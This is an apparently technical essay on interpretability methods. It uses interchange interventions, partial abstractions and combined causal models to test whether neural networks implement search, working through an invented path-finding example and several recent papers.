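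| 6, long | works | works | works | fails | fails | – |

Of the 30 swaps between different instances, 17 work, so IIA is 57%. Every swap from a short source into a long base works, but none works in the other direction. An edge between two instances requires swaps to work in both directions, so only 4 of the 15 possible edges remain. Instances 1, 2 and 3 form one group, 4 and 5 form another, and 6 is on its own. A classifier given the path lengths could separate the first group from the rest with a cutoff anywhere between three and seven edges.

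A real test would need more variables, such as the frontier after each step. The method of Li and colleagues puts an edge between two inputs only if the swaps work for every variable. If there were five frontiers, each swap worked 98% of the time in each direction, and failures were independent, only about 82% of pairs would have an edge. A nearly correct account of a long search could therefore miss the 0.98 cutoff. Li and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and say their experiments mostly test hypotheses with a single variable.

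### Groups that pass because nothing changes

Instances 4 and 5 form a group even though the network doesn't search in either. They pass because both have the answer d, so the high-level model predicts that a swap between them will change nothing.

The same problem affects Li and colleagues' third experiment, which used the RAVEL benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B completed sentences such as "People in Paris speak". The researchers used a version of distributed alignment search to look for a subspace that holds a city's language but not its country, continent or other attributes. On new pairs of cities, IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs had an edge. The grouping method then found one group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%.

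Copying the language of one English-speaking city into another should leave the answer as "English", so a subspace that had no effect on the model's answers would pass this test too. It would also produce much the same groups, since only pairs of cities with the same language would pass, and the most common languages would form the largest groups. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general. The 98% figure can't establish even that it separates those few languages. Their classifier predicted the groups from the model's activations with 90% accuracy, but this shows only that the activations contain information about the language, not that the subspace uses it.

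In their earlier work in 2020, Geiger and colleagues accepted a group only if it contained examples of both entailment relations, because otherwise no swap would change the output. Without this safeguard, a location with no effect would have looked excellent. Each relation accounts for half of the 2,678 examples, so if the network answered nearly all of them correctly, such a location would have produced cliques of about 1,300 members. The comparison with random edges doesn't rule this out, because such a location produces a very regular pattern of edges.

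The 2021 version required at least one pair for which the swap should change the output. That shows that the network uses the variable somewhere in the group, but one pair is a very low minimum for a clique of 383 inputs, which contains 73,153 pairs. A better rule would require a minimum number of *informative pairs*, for which the hypothesis predicts a change, and require that their success rate be reported separately.

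By this standard, the two groups in the logic task provide very different amounts of evidence. When "A and B" is false, some answers are true and others false, so many swaps should change the answer, and they do. When "A and B" is true, every answer is true, so no swap should change it. The evidence for the full formula therefore comes from the first group and from the separate alignments that Li and colleagues found for the other variables. For a path-finding network, a group of short instances should include many frontiers that lead to different answers.

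### Inputs that the network gets wrong

Li and colleagues keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly because their high-level models always give the right answer. When the network makes a mistake, it disagrees with the high-level model even without a swap, so including these inputs would mix failures of the explanation with the network's ordinary errors.

Studying only the inputs that a network answers correctly can hide its shortcuts, because errors are some of the best evidence of them. Suppose a network searches correctly on 60 short graphs and guesses from edge counts on 40 long ones, getting half of those right. Keeping only the graphs it answers correctly leaves all 60 short graphs but only 20 long ones, so the share of graphs on which the network searches appears to rise from 60% to 75%. This also removes every long graph on which the shortcut fails, so on those that remain,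 the shortcut and a complete search would give the same answer.

The filter would also remove the forgotten chess puzzles, even though the network may have looked ahead in them.

The filter matters more when the network is less accurate. The logic network was 99.7% accurate and Gemma over 98%, so Li and colleagues lost few inputs. BERT was about 88% accurate on the sentences with several quantifiers, so the filter would remove about one example in eight. For a path-finding network tested far beyond its capacity, it could remove most of the inputs.

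Researchers can still use the filter to find an alignment and then test the inputs it removed. They could copy the internal values from a graph the network got wrong into one it got right. If the network then gives the answer we would expect from a search, the search probably worked on the first graph and something else caused the error. If it doesn't, the search may never have finished.

In the invented example, the opposite swap, copying a search result from a short graph into a long one, makes the network use that result. So the network can still read a search result on long graphs, but has none to read. Another option is to include the shortcut in the high-level model, so that it also predicts the network's errors. The result is a combined model, which uses different algorithms for different inputs.

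Researchers should always report the number of inputs on which the search description holds as a share of all inputs, including those the network got wrong.

### When two causes always agree

A partial abstraction can pass every test on its subset and still misidentify the cause. Consider a program that takes two numbers, copies the first into an intermediate value and outputs that value, ignoring the second number. Suppose the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and in a high-level model the second number sets the intermediate value. This model passes every test because the two numbers are always equal.

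This model passes every test on these inputs. The second number always matches the intermediate value, and replacing that value with 0 or 1 changes the output as predicted. But the second number has no effect on the program's output. Given the input (1, 0), the model predicts 0, but the program outputs 1.

Restricting the inputs can create this kind of coincidence. In the invented path-finding example, the first vertex on the shortest route is always the neighbour with the most edges. The network does search on instances 1, 2 and 3, but swaps within that group can't show it, because a network that counted edges and stored the result in the same place would also pass every one.

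One reply is to add to the description that the high-level model holds when the two numbers are equal. Its predictions are then all correct, which may be enough for someone who only wants to predict the output on such inputs. But the explanation is still wrong, and anyone who tried to control the program by changing the second number would fail.

A more useful reply is to test inputs where the coincidence fails, even if they are rare or lie outside the group. Testing (1, 0) shows which number matters. For the path-finding network, a similar test would use a short graph in which a neighbour of s that isn't on the route has the most edges.

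Researchers can only test for coincidences they have thought of. One can always construct another network that does the same thing on every tested input and something different elsewhere. Extending the description beyond the tested inputs therefore requires an assumption about which other inputs are similar enough for it to apply.

### Can the boundary be stated in advance?

If researchers choose a group of inputs by looking at which swaps succeed, success within that group is weak evidence for the search description. With enough ways to divide the inputs, even a poor hypothesis will look good on some groups. The evidence is stronger if researchers predict where the description will stop working and then confirm the prediction on new inputs.

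In a path-finding network, path length is the obvious candidate for what separates the inputs where the search description holds from the rest. The theory by Ye and colleagues gives limits of 9 edges for two layers and 27 for three. If the groups of inputs found by swaps ended at those lengths, the match would be hard to dismiss as a coincidence.

Path length alone probably won't be enough, though, since their standard transformer failed on graphs made of two cliques, where paths are very short. Branching (how many edges leave each vertex) may also matter. Researchers would have to vary the two separately, using short paths in sparse graphs and long paths in dense ones.

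In the Gemma experiment, internal features predicted successful swaps better than position did, which suggests that a simple rule may capture only part of the boundary. But unlike a classifier based on activations, a rule based on path length is usable before running the network and suggests why the search stops working. Li and colleagues also tested their Gemma classifiers only on new inputs of the same kind, so their results don't show whether the boundary would hold on other kinds.

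In a related paper, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) considered models that solve familiar inputs with a known mechanism. They studied whether checking for that mechanism on an unfamiliar input predicts if the model's answer will be right.

In one of Huang and colleagues' five tasks, the model completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. The known mechanism has a variable for whether the answer is the first or the second name. To assess a new sentence, the researchers use a method they call *counterfactual simulation*. They copy the activations for this variable from the new sentence into several other sentences that the model completes correctly. If the value is "first", the model should then name the first person in each of them. The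 new sentence's score depends on how often the model names the person the copied value indicates.

They measured its success with AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. When the names came from another language, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. On these inputs, counterfactual simulation predicted the model's errors with an AUC-ROC of 0.997. The model's own confidence reached at most 0.767, and a probe on the last token of the prompt reached 0.607.

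In a task about whether a price lies between two limits, the probe scored 0.955 on familiar inputs but only 0.627 after the researchers changed the currency format. Counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. Across ten changes of this kind, counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

The method depends on knowing the mechanism. It predicted errors no better than the model's confidence did on familiar exam questions from many subjects, where researchers understand only the shared multiple-choice format. IIA and AUC-ROC generally rose together, but some early-layer representations had a high IIA and predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model can easily compute the values that these representations encode, whether or not its final answer is right.

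The same problem could arise with search, which Huang and colleagues did not study. A network may compute the frontier after the first step correctly on every graph, so checking that frontier would reveal little about whether the search reaches the target. Later frontiers should be more informative. To check them, researchers could copy a frontier from a new graph into several short graphs where they have already confirmed that the network searches, and see whether the network continues from there as the algorithm predicts.

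They would also need to distinguish correct answers from search. Huang and colleagues predict whether an answer is right, but a path-finding network can use a shortcut to answer a long instance correctly. If the copied frontiers fail and the answer is still right, the network probably found it in some other way. A partial abstraction should exclude such inputs from its description of search, and accuracy alone would not identify them.

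## When is a mixture of algorithms the better description?

If a path-finding network searches short graphs and counts edges on long ones, a partial abstraction describes only its behavior on the short ones. We may want one description that covers both. For this, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger propose *combined models* in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. A combined model divides the inputs into groups and uses a different high-level model for each.

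### Combining high-level models

They developed the idea on GPT-2-small, which they fine-tuned to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. The network always gets the sum right, and they wanted to know how much of the adding it has done by each layer. They wrote a small high-level model for each possible stage. For example, one stores only X and does all the adding at the end, while another stores X + Y and then adds Z.

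Pîslar and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for each stored value in a 256-dimensional subspace at every layer. Up to layer 4, they could find X, Y and Z separately. At layer 11, they could find only the complete sum. In the layers between, every hypothesis about an intermediate stage was only partly accurate. The X + Y hypothesis did better than the Y + Z one, probably because GPT-2 can use X when it processes Y but can't use Z, which comes later. Since the change was gradual, they concluded that at any one of these layers the network represents different quantities for different inputs.

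A combined model expresses this as follows. Take several high-level models with the same inputs and outputs, and assign a group of inputs Δⱼ to each model j. An intermediate variable V that belongs to model j then has the value

$$V(x) = \begin{cases} V_j(x) & \text{if } x \in \Delta_j \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where ∅ means that the variable is empty. The output follows the rule of whichever model the input belongs to. In the paper's illustration, the combined model adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first if X is between 4 and 6, and adds all three at once if X is larger. For 2 + 5 + 4 it stores 7 as X + Y, and for 5 + 2 + 4 it stores 6 as Y + Z.

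The model that adds everything at once is the *trivial model*. It stores the finished answer and outputs it, so it makes no claim about intermediate steps and can't be wrong about them. (It does still assume that the chosen subspace carries everything in the input that affects the answer. In the addition task 256 dimensions were enough for this at every layer.)

Assigning every input to the trivial model gives a perfect IIA and explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report two numbers. *Faithfulness* is IIA, and *strength* is the share of inputs that the trivial model doesn't handle:

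$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{trivial}}|}{|I|}$$

Moving difficult inputs to the trivial model raises faithfulness and lowers strength.

### How inputs get their model

Pîslar and colleagues group inputs by running every swap between every pair, separately for each high-level model. A pair scores 1 if the swap works in both directions, 0.5 if it works in one, and 0 if it works in neither. A group's IIA is the average score of its pairs.

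For each model, the program sorts the inputs by their number of successful connections and builds a group, keeping an input only if the group's IIA stays at or above a threshold λ. (In the paper's main text, the program stops when the next input would make IIA exceed λ, but the pseudocode and worked example show that "exceed" should be "fall below".) The program assigns the largest group to its model, then repeats the process with the remaining inputs until no model can take any more. It assigns the rest to the trivial model.

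The half points can mislead when the threshold is low. In the invented example with six graphs, copying a search result from a short graph into a long one worked, but the reverse failed, so each such pair scores 0.5. At a threshold of 1, the search model covers the three short graphs. At 0.7 it also covers two of the long ones, because the ten pairs among these five graphs score 7 points in total. Its strength rises from 50% to 83%, although the search supplies the answer in only three of the six graphs.

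### Results on addition and logic

At layer 7 of the addition network, combinations covered more inputs than single models did when the threshold was between 0.9 and 1. For example, the models that store X or Y alone and the X + Y model covered more inputs together than any of them did separately. The combination of all the models was the strongest. At a threshold of 0.8, the advantage disappeared.

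The second task was to evaluate logical formulas such as "not (X and not Y)". Each formula has two truth values, an "and" or an "or" between them, and three places where a "not" may appear, which gives 64 possible inputs. The network could work from the inside out, or it could first move the outer "not" inwards using De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (A and B)" into "(not A) or (not B)". Pîslar and colleagues wrote high-level models for the steps of both methods and tested them at layer 10.

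At 100% faithfulness, no single model covered more than half of the inputs. A combination of the model that stores X and the model that stores X after its own "not" (if it has one) covered 75%. Another combination, which included a step from the De Morgan method, covered 88%. At 80% faithfulness, every model, single or combined, covered all the inputs.

Some of this advantage is built into the method, because the program starts with the largest group of inputs that any member of the combination can handle and then only adds to it. A combination should therefore rarely cover less than its best member, so the size of the gain is more informative than its existence.

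The logic task is also easy to pass. Even if the subspace meant to hold X had no effect on the network's answer, the 32 inputs with X true, half of all inputs, would still form a group with an IIA of 100%, because swaps between them should change nothing. A second subspace with no effect, meant to hold X after its own "not", could cover 16 of the other 32, for a total of 75%. These figures match the reported ones, and the paper gives no baseline that would rule this explanation out. The 88% is harder to explain this way. If each model gets only one group, two subspaces with no effect can cover at most 75%, so the network must use at least one of the two variables in that combination.

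By the same calculation, a threshold of 0.8 is too low for this task. Swapping X should change the answer in only about a quarter of all pairs, so a subspace with no effect would reach an IIA of about 75%. The addition task is a much better test, because two random inputs have the same X only about a tenth of the time.

### A combined model for paths

Pîslar and colleagues combined models at one layer that each describe a stage in computing the same sum. Search and a shortcut are different computations, so using combined models for them extends the method. Repeating the analysis at several layers can help tell the two situations apart. If the network is further along on some inputs than on others, the groups should change from layer to layer. If it uses different algorithms, the boundary between short and long graphs should stay in the same place once it appears.

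Suppose again that the network has to name the first vertex on the shortest route from s to t. Let d be the length of that route. A combined model that uses breadth-first search up to length k and degree counting beyond it needs two variables:

$$R = \begin{cases} \text{first vertex on the route} & d \le k \\ \varnothing & d > k \end{cases} \qquad D = \begin{cases} \varnothing & d \le k \\ \text{neighbour of } s \text{ with most edges} & d > k \end{cases}$$

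The output is R if d is at most k and D otherwise. Unlike a description of the search alone, this model predicts the network's mistakes. On a long graph, it predicts that the network will name the neighbour with the most edges even when that neighbour isn't on the route. A fuller version would also include the frontier after each step.

The predictions for swaps depend on how the network chooses between R and D. Under the definition by Pîslar and colleagues, the base input's group determines which one the network uses. The network might instead compute D for every graph and use it whenever R is empty. The table shows what each version predicts when an experimenter copies R from the source into the base.

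| Base | Source | If the base's path length decides | If an empty R decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | source's route vertex | source's route vertex |
| Short | Long | no prediction | base's neighbour with most edges |
| Long | Short | base's neighbour with most edges | source's route vertex |
| Long | Long | base's neighbour with most edges | base's neighbour with most edges |

The two versions agree within each group and differ only on cross-group pairs. For a short base and a long source, the original definition gives no prediction, because the output rule must use R and R is now empty. The invented network behaves as in the last column. A combined model that chooses by path length would therefore score 100% within both groups and still be wrong about how this network works.

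To test for degree counting, the experimenter has to copy D between two long graphs. If the network counts degrees, it should then output the neighbour with the most edges in the source graph. Copying R between the graphs changes nothing, so it isn't evidence for degree counting.

Swapping frontiers can make the search fail even when both graphs have short routes to t. If the vertex on the source's frontier is seven edges from t in the base graph, the search may run out of steps after the swap. A model that chooses by the base's path length would then rely on a search result that doesn't exist, while a model that uses D whenever the search fails can still make a prediction.

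The method in the paper would miss these differences. When it tests each single model, it runs swaps on all pairs of inputs, including pairs that end up in different groups. But once it has divided the inputs, it averages only the scores within each group, and the paper describes no test of the combined model on cross-group pairs. If 64 inputs split into groups of 32, 16 and 16, only 736 of the 2,016 pairs lie within a group, so a faithfulness score of 100% would leave out almost two-thirds of the pairs. Li and colleagues, who use a similar grouping method, do look at swaps between groups and treat a low IIA there as a sign that the hypothesis lacks a variable.

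### Switching, adding and overriding

Dividing the inputs makes sense if the network uses one algorithm on some inputs and another on others. The networks described earlier mix algorithms in other ways. Ye and colleagues' connectivity networks add a search-like signal and a degree signal on every input, and the chess network sometimes finds a move by look-ahead and then overrides it in its last layers.

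A small example shows why a division doesn't fit a network that adds a search score to a heuristic score. Suppose a network gives each neighbour of s one point per edge, plus three points if the search picks it. In the base graph, the neighbours a, b and c have 3, 5 and 1 edges, and the search picks a, so a wins with 6 points to b's 5. In the source graph, the search picks c, and c wins. If an experimenter copies the search signal from the source graph into the base graph, a drops to 3 points, c rises to 4 and b still has 5. The network then outputs b, which the search didn't pick in either graph.

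The swap between the two graphs fails, even though the network's answers match the search on both and would place both in the search group. Whether a swap works depends on both the edge counts in the base and the vertex that the experimenter copies from the source. Success therefore depends on the pair of inputs, so dividing individual inputs into groups can only approximate it. A single high-level model that adds both signals on every input would predict b correctly.

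A single model also suits a network that runs look-ahead on every input and sometimes overrides the result in a later step. A mixture that divides the inputs by whether the override happens would give the same answers as the network, but its look-ahead variable would be empty on overridden inputs, where the network still computes a look-ahead result.

Cross-group swaps are the natural test for switching. If a network switches, one column of the table should hold for nearly all pairs, regardless of edge counts. If it adds, the outcome should depend on the counts, so a search result copied into a long graph would determine the network's choice when the neighbours have similar numbers of edges, but not when one has far more than the rest.

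Removing one component makes adding easier to detect. If a network switches between algorithms, removing the degree counter should leave the scores on short graphs unchanged, but if it adds their scores, the removal should change the scores on nearly every graph. The answer may stay the same even when the scores change, so the experimenter has to compare the scores for each vertex as well as the final answers. In the connectivity networks, the same weights carry both signals, so switching off units would damage both. The experimenter would instead have to subtract the part of the weights that counts degrees. Removing a component can also disturb later layers in ways unrelated to how the algorithms mix, so a change on short graphs is weaker evidence of adding than no change is of switching.

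Researchers can look for an override by reading out the network's answer at earlier layers, as in the chess experiments. They can confirm it with a swap, which copies the search result from the overridden input into one where no override occurs. The network should then give the answer that its search found on the first input. A network that had switched to a shortcut on the first input would have no search result to copy.

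### Three ways to remember who loves pie

The best-studied mixture of this kind comes from a retrieval task. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave language models lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked questions such as "Who loves pie?" Earlier work had concluded that models retrieve the answer by the position of its clause, the hypothesis that Li and colleagues tested with ten sentences.

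Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two further mechanisms. A *lexical* mechanism looks for the clause that contains the word in the question. A *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself. This indirect route is useful because these models process text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", so matching the word "tea" can't lead directly back to "Tim".

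To separate the mechanisms, the researchers designed pairs of prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer after a swap:

| | Clauses, in order | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Source | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They copied the activations at the last position of the source prompt into the base run, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. If the copied information is a position, it refers to the second clause, and the model should answer "jam". If it is the name Ann, the model should answer "ale", and if it is a pointer to pie, the model should answer "pie". If copying has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

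The answer "pie" could also mean that the experimenter had copied a finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the source so that its answer was "cod", which doesn't appear in the base prompt. The model did not answer "cod" after the swap, but it did when they made the same swap one layer later. The activations at the earlier layer therefore held a pointer whose target was missing from the base prompt. A test for search needs a similar check, because copying a finished answer can look like copying a search result.

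With 20 clauses, position largely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in Gemma-2-2B, and many of the answers that no mechanism predicted were close to the position that the positional mechanism indicated. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms contributed most in the middle. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

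The researchers then wrote a high-level model that adds the three mechanisms. If they point to clauses i_P, i_L and i_R, the score of the answer in clause i is

$$Y_i = w_{pos}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{lex}[i_L]\,\mathbb{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{ref}[i_R]\,\mathbb{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on clause i_P, with a width σ that changes with position. It gives some support to neighbouring clauses, especially in the middle of the list. The other two terms each support a single clause, with weights that depend on that clause's position.

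To fit the weights, the researchers ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, and averaged the model's probabilities for each combination. They used 70% of the combinations for fitting and kept the rest for validation and testing. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the predicted and actual probabilities are identical.

| High-level model | Average agreement |
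|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, but position supports only one clause | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.50 |
| Position only, supporting one clause | 0.44 |

Position alone did worse than treating all clauses as equally likely, because it puts all the probability on one clause, which is often the wrong one. How much the other two mechanisms, lexical and reflexive, contributed depended on which word was the answer. When it was the first word of its group, removing the lexical term barely changed agreement (0.94), but removing the reflexive term lowered it to 0.69. When it was the last word, removing the lexical term lowered agreement to 0.75, and removing the reflexive term left it at 0.92.

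The 0.95 compares averaged probabilities, so unlike an IIA of 95%, it doesn't show how often the high-level model predicts an individual answer. Middling scores on this scale also mean little, since equal probabilities already score 0.50. And the equation leaves out an interaction the researchers observed. When the lexical and positional mechanisms pointed to nearby clauses, the lexical signal became stronger and the positional one weaker, but a simple sum treats them as independent.

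Gur-Arieh and colleagues say they follow Pîslar and colleagues in combining several causal models, but their equation uses all three mechanisms on every input. This changes how to interpret the groups that Li and colleagues found in the same task, where the positional hypothesis failed mostly in the middle of the list. The weighted model suggests that position contributes there too, but less precisely, so the other mechanisms often determine the answer. The grouping correctly identifies where position is enough to predict the answer, but it doesn't show that the model stops using position elsewhere.

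The weights can also change with the kind of input. When the researchers put filler sentences between the clauses, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became slightly stronger but less precise. A mixture fitted to small graphs might likewise have the wrong weights for large ones.

### What decides between the algorithms?

A combined model is incomplete unless it specifies what makes the network use one algorithm or the other. The program by Pîslar and colleagues produces lists of inputs, with no variable that determines which algorithm is used. This mattered little in their tasks, because the lists covered every possible input. But nobody can list every graph, so a combined model of path-finding needs a rule for when the network uses each algorithm.

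Path length is an awkward rule for the network to follow because it can't determine that t is more than k edges away until it has searched k steps without finding it. To choose before searching, it would have to use something easier to compute, such as the total number of edges. Researchers could test this on graphs that have many edges but a short route to t. If the network uses the shortcut there, it is choosing by the number of edges rather than path length.

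The network may instead start a search on every graph and use the shortcut when the search finds nothing. Saying that it searches only short graphs would then be misleading, because it searches all of them and finishes only on the short ones. The cross-group swaps in the table can support this explanation, since it predicts that a search result copied into a long graph should determine the answer.

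If the network has a separate variable for choosing between search and the shortcut, an experimenter should be able to change that variable alone. Copying its "use the shortcut" value from a run on a long graph into a run on a short one, while leaving the correct search result in place, should make the network output the neighbour with the most edges.

A network could use more than one algorithm even if we don't find such a variable. Suppose a network adds its signals, and a successful search is worth 50 points while edge counts rarely exceed 10. The search then determines the output whenever it reaches t, and the edge counts determine it otherwise. The network behaves as if it switches between the two algorithms, although no part of it selects which one to use.

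For such a network, the weighted model from the retrieval task could be adapted to give each neighbour v of s the score

$$Y_v = w(d)\,\mathbb{1}\{v = R\} + u \cdot \deg(v)$$

where R is now the vertex that the search favours, w(d) is the weight of the search at path length d, deg(v) is the number of edges at v, and u is the weight of each edge. Researchers could estimate both weights from swaps between graphs where the search and the edge counts favour different vertices. If w(d) stays high up to some length k and then drops to zero, dividing the graphs at k loses very little, and the combined model is a good summary. If w(d) declines gradually, there is a range of lengths at which the answer depends on both signals, and any boundary between "search" and "shortcut" would be arbitrary there.

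## When should neither description be used?

A partial abstraction and a combined model both assign an algorithm to a group of inputs. Such a description explains little if incompatible algorithms fit the group equally well, or if it has so many exceptions that a list of answers would be just as short. It can also mislead if the network relies on search to varying degrees, with no clear boundary between searching and not searching.

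### Several algorithms can fit one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the usual standards for explaining a network lead to a single explanation. The researchers trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

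They tried two strategies. The first was to look for a circuit that reproduces the network's answers by itself, then interpret its neurons as logical operations such as "and" and "or". In the XOR network, 85 circuits gave perfect answers, and these allowed 45,543 interpretations in total, or about 536 per circuit. The second strategy was to start from an algorithm and look for parts of the network that match its variables, as the tests for search do. This produced 159 perfect matches for two different algorithms.

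These numbers come from a tiny network and a task with only four possible inputs. Each variable therefore allows just 16 ordered pairs of base and source, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. A path-finding task allows far more pairs, but a larger network also has more places where a match could occur by chance. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* showed that flexible alignments add to this problem, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that even linear alignments can produce spurious matches.

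One response is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues consider accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, even if another does so equally well. Another response is to choose the simplest explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) counts simplicity as a virtue of explanations, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example where simplicity doesn't help.

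Suppose a network copies its input X into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone is enough to produce the right answer. A circuit with only A is as simple as one with only B, so we can't choose between them by simplicity, and each leaves out half of the network.

An interchange intervention does better. If X is 0 and the experimenter copies A = 1 from another input, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Copying B likewise rules out the circuit with only A, leaving the circuit with both units. This worked because the experimenter knew which swaps to try. In a large network, a backup pathway may be active on only some inputs, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the right swaps in such a network as an open problem.

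Some researchers believe that a network runs one particular algorithm whether or not anyone can identify it. Even if they are right, they need evidence to show which algorithm it is. When no available swap can provide that evidence, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the remaining explanations instead of picking one.

A path-finding network can still be described as searching if all the remaining candidates search, such as one that searches forwards from the start and one that searches backwards from the target. The word "search" becomes unjustified when some of the remaining candidates search and others don't.

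### When exceptions cost more than the algorithm saves

"The network searches up to nine edges, with 20 exceptions" is an informative description. But with enough exceptions, we might as well list the network's answers. One way to find that point is to compare the length in bits of the rule plus its exceptions with that of the list.

Suppose researchers run 1,000 swaps on a network that has to name one of eight neighbours of s. An answer takes 3 bits, because 2³ = 8, so a table of all the answers takes 3,000 bits. (The table lists answers after swaps because a search and a shortcut can give the same ordinary answers.)

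Now suppose that a program for the search algorithm takes 400 bits, and a rule for when it applies takes 100. The rule covers 600 of the swaps. The answers to the other 400 still have to be listed, which takes 1,200 bits. Each exception among the 600 takes 13 bits, 10 to identify the swap and 3 to give the answer. With e exceptions, the total is

$$400 + 100 + 1200 + 13e = 1700 + 13e$$

| Description | Program | Rule | Answers outside the rule | Exceptions | Total bits |
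|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of answers | – | – | – | – | 3,000 |
| Search, 20 exceptions | 400 | 100 | 1,200 | 260 | 1,960 |
| Search, 100 exceptions | 400 | 100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 3,000 |
| Search with a longer program, no exceptions | 2,000 | 100 | 1,200 | 0 | 3,300 |

With 100 exceptions, the search description is no shorter than the table, even though it correctly predicts 83% of the swaps it covers.

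A combined model would replace the list of 400 answers with a shortcut rule. If that rule takes 200 bits and each exception takes 12, it saves space only if it gets at most 83 of the 400 swaps wrong. The rule for when each algorithm applies can also become too long. A limit on path length is short, but a classifier with 1,000 8-bit weights would take 8,000 bits, more than the whole table. Classifiers based on internal features, like those Li and colleagues trained, may therefore predict the boundary well without shortening the description.

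The result depends on the language used to write the description. In a programming language with a built-in command for breadth-first search, the program might take only 20 bits. In a more basic language it might take 2,000, which would make the search description longer than the table even without exceptions, as in the last row.

Instead of identifying each exception, we could use one bit for each of the 600 swaps to mark whether it is an exception. The search description could then have up to 233 exceptions, rather than 99, and still be shorter than the table.

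The program's length matters less as the number of swaps grows. With 10,000 swaps in the same proportions, even the 2,000-bit program leaves room for 993 exceptions among the 6,000 swaps it covers. But if exceptions make up a constant share of the swaps, the number of bits needed to describe them keeps growing.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say it is still an open question how to measure an explanation's simplicity. Until it is settled, researchers could at least choose the language for their explanations before they see the results, and check whether other reasonable languages lead to the same conclusion.

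### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Philosophers have long asked what makes a physical system run a particular computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) requires the system's causal relations, as well as its states, to match those of the computation. If matching states were enough, almost anything would run almost any program. On this account, a system implements an algorithm if we can re-describe the system in new variables, and group those variables, so that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the result. The paper calls the re-description a *translation*, and the rotation in distributed alignment search is one example.

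How much this requires depends on which translations we allow. In the earlier task of deciding whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, the natural algorithm checks each pair separately. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that checks the first pair but has no separate step for the second, and computes the final answer directly from all four objects.

Even so, we can use the circuit's two stored values to work out whether the second pair matches. If the first pair matches and the final answer is "same relation", the second pair must match too. With this translation, the circuit implements the natural algorithm. But to set the first-pair variable to "no match", an experimenter has to change the stored value and rewrite the rule for the final answer.

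Geiger and colleagues accept this as implementation in a minimal sense, because the translation gives full control over the circuit. But they don't think every such implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should help predict what the system does on new inputs, and it probably won't if the translation has little to do with how the system works. By the same reasoning, a network could implement breadth-first search in the minimal sense without computing a frontier itself, as long as we can calculate the frontier from other values.

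Strictly speaking, implementation can't be partial. If a network follows the natural algorithm except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match, it implements a slightly different algorithm that includes this exception. Geiger and colleagues nevertheless see reasons to prefer the simpler, slightly inaccurate description. It may predict more, and it lets us call the odd case a mistake, whereas under the exact description the network is doing just what the algorithm requires.

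Approximate abstraction allows a description to fit a network to some degree, whereas partial abstraction requires an exact fit but only on some inputs. Neither definition specifies how good an approximation must be to explain anything. If a path-finding network put a wrong vertex on the frontier in one graph out of a thousand, "breadth-first search with an occasional error" would be a useful description. If it did so in a third of all graphs, including every graph in which some vertex had many edges, the supposed errors would be a regular part of how the network works and would belong in the high-level model.

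### When searching is a matter of degree

Consider again a network that adds a search signal to the edge count of each neighbour of s. Suppose the signal is worth

$$w(d) = 10 \times 0.8^{d}$$

points when the target is d edges away. The vertex picked by the search then wins against a rival with five more edges if d is at most 3. If the rival has three more edges, it wins up to d = 5, and if the rival has one more edge, up to d = 10.

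Any single cutoff on path length would misdescribe this network. Limiting the search description to paths of length 3 or less leaves out many longer graphs where the search still determines the answer, and extending it to length 10 takes in many where it doesn't. Dividing the network's behavior into "search" and "not search" therefore fails, but a high-level model that adds the two signals would predict every answer, so the network still has an exact algorithmic description.

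The definition of search is also imprecise. The chess network seems to look ahead along one or two lines of play, and there is no obvious number of lines at which look-ahead becomes search.

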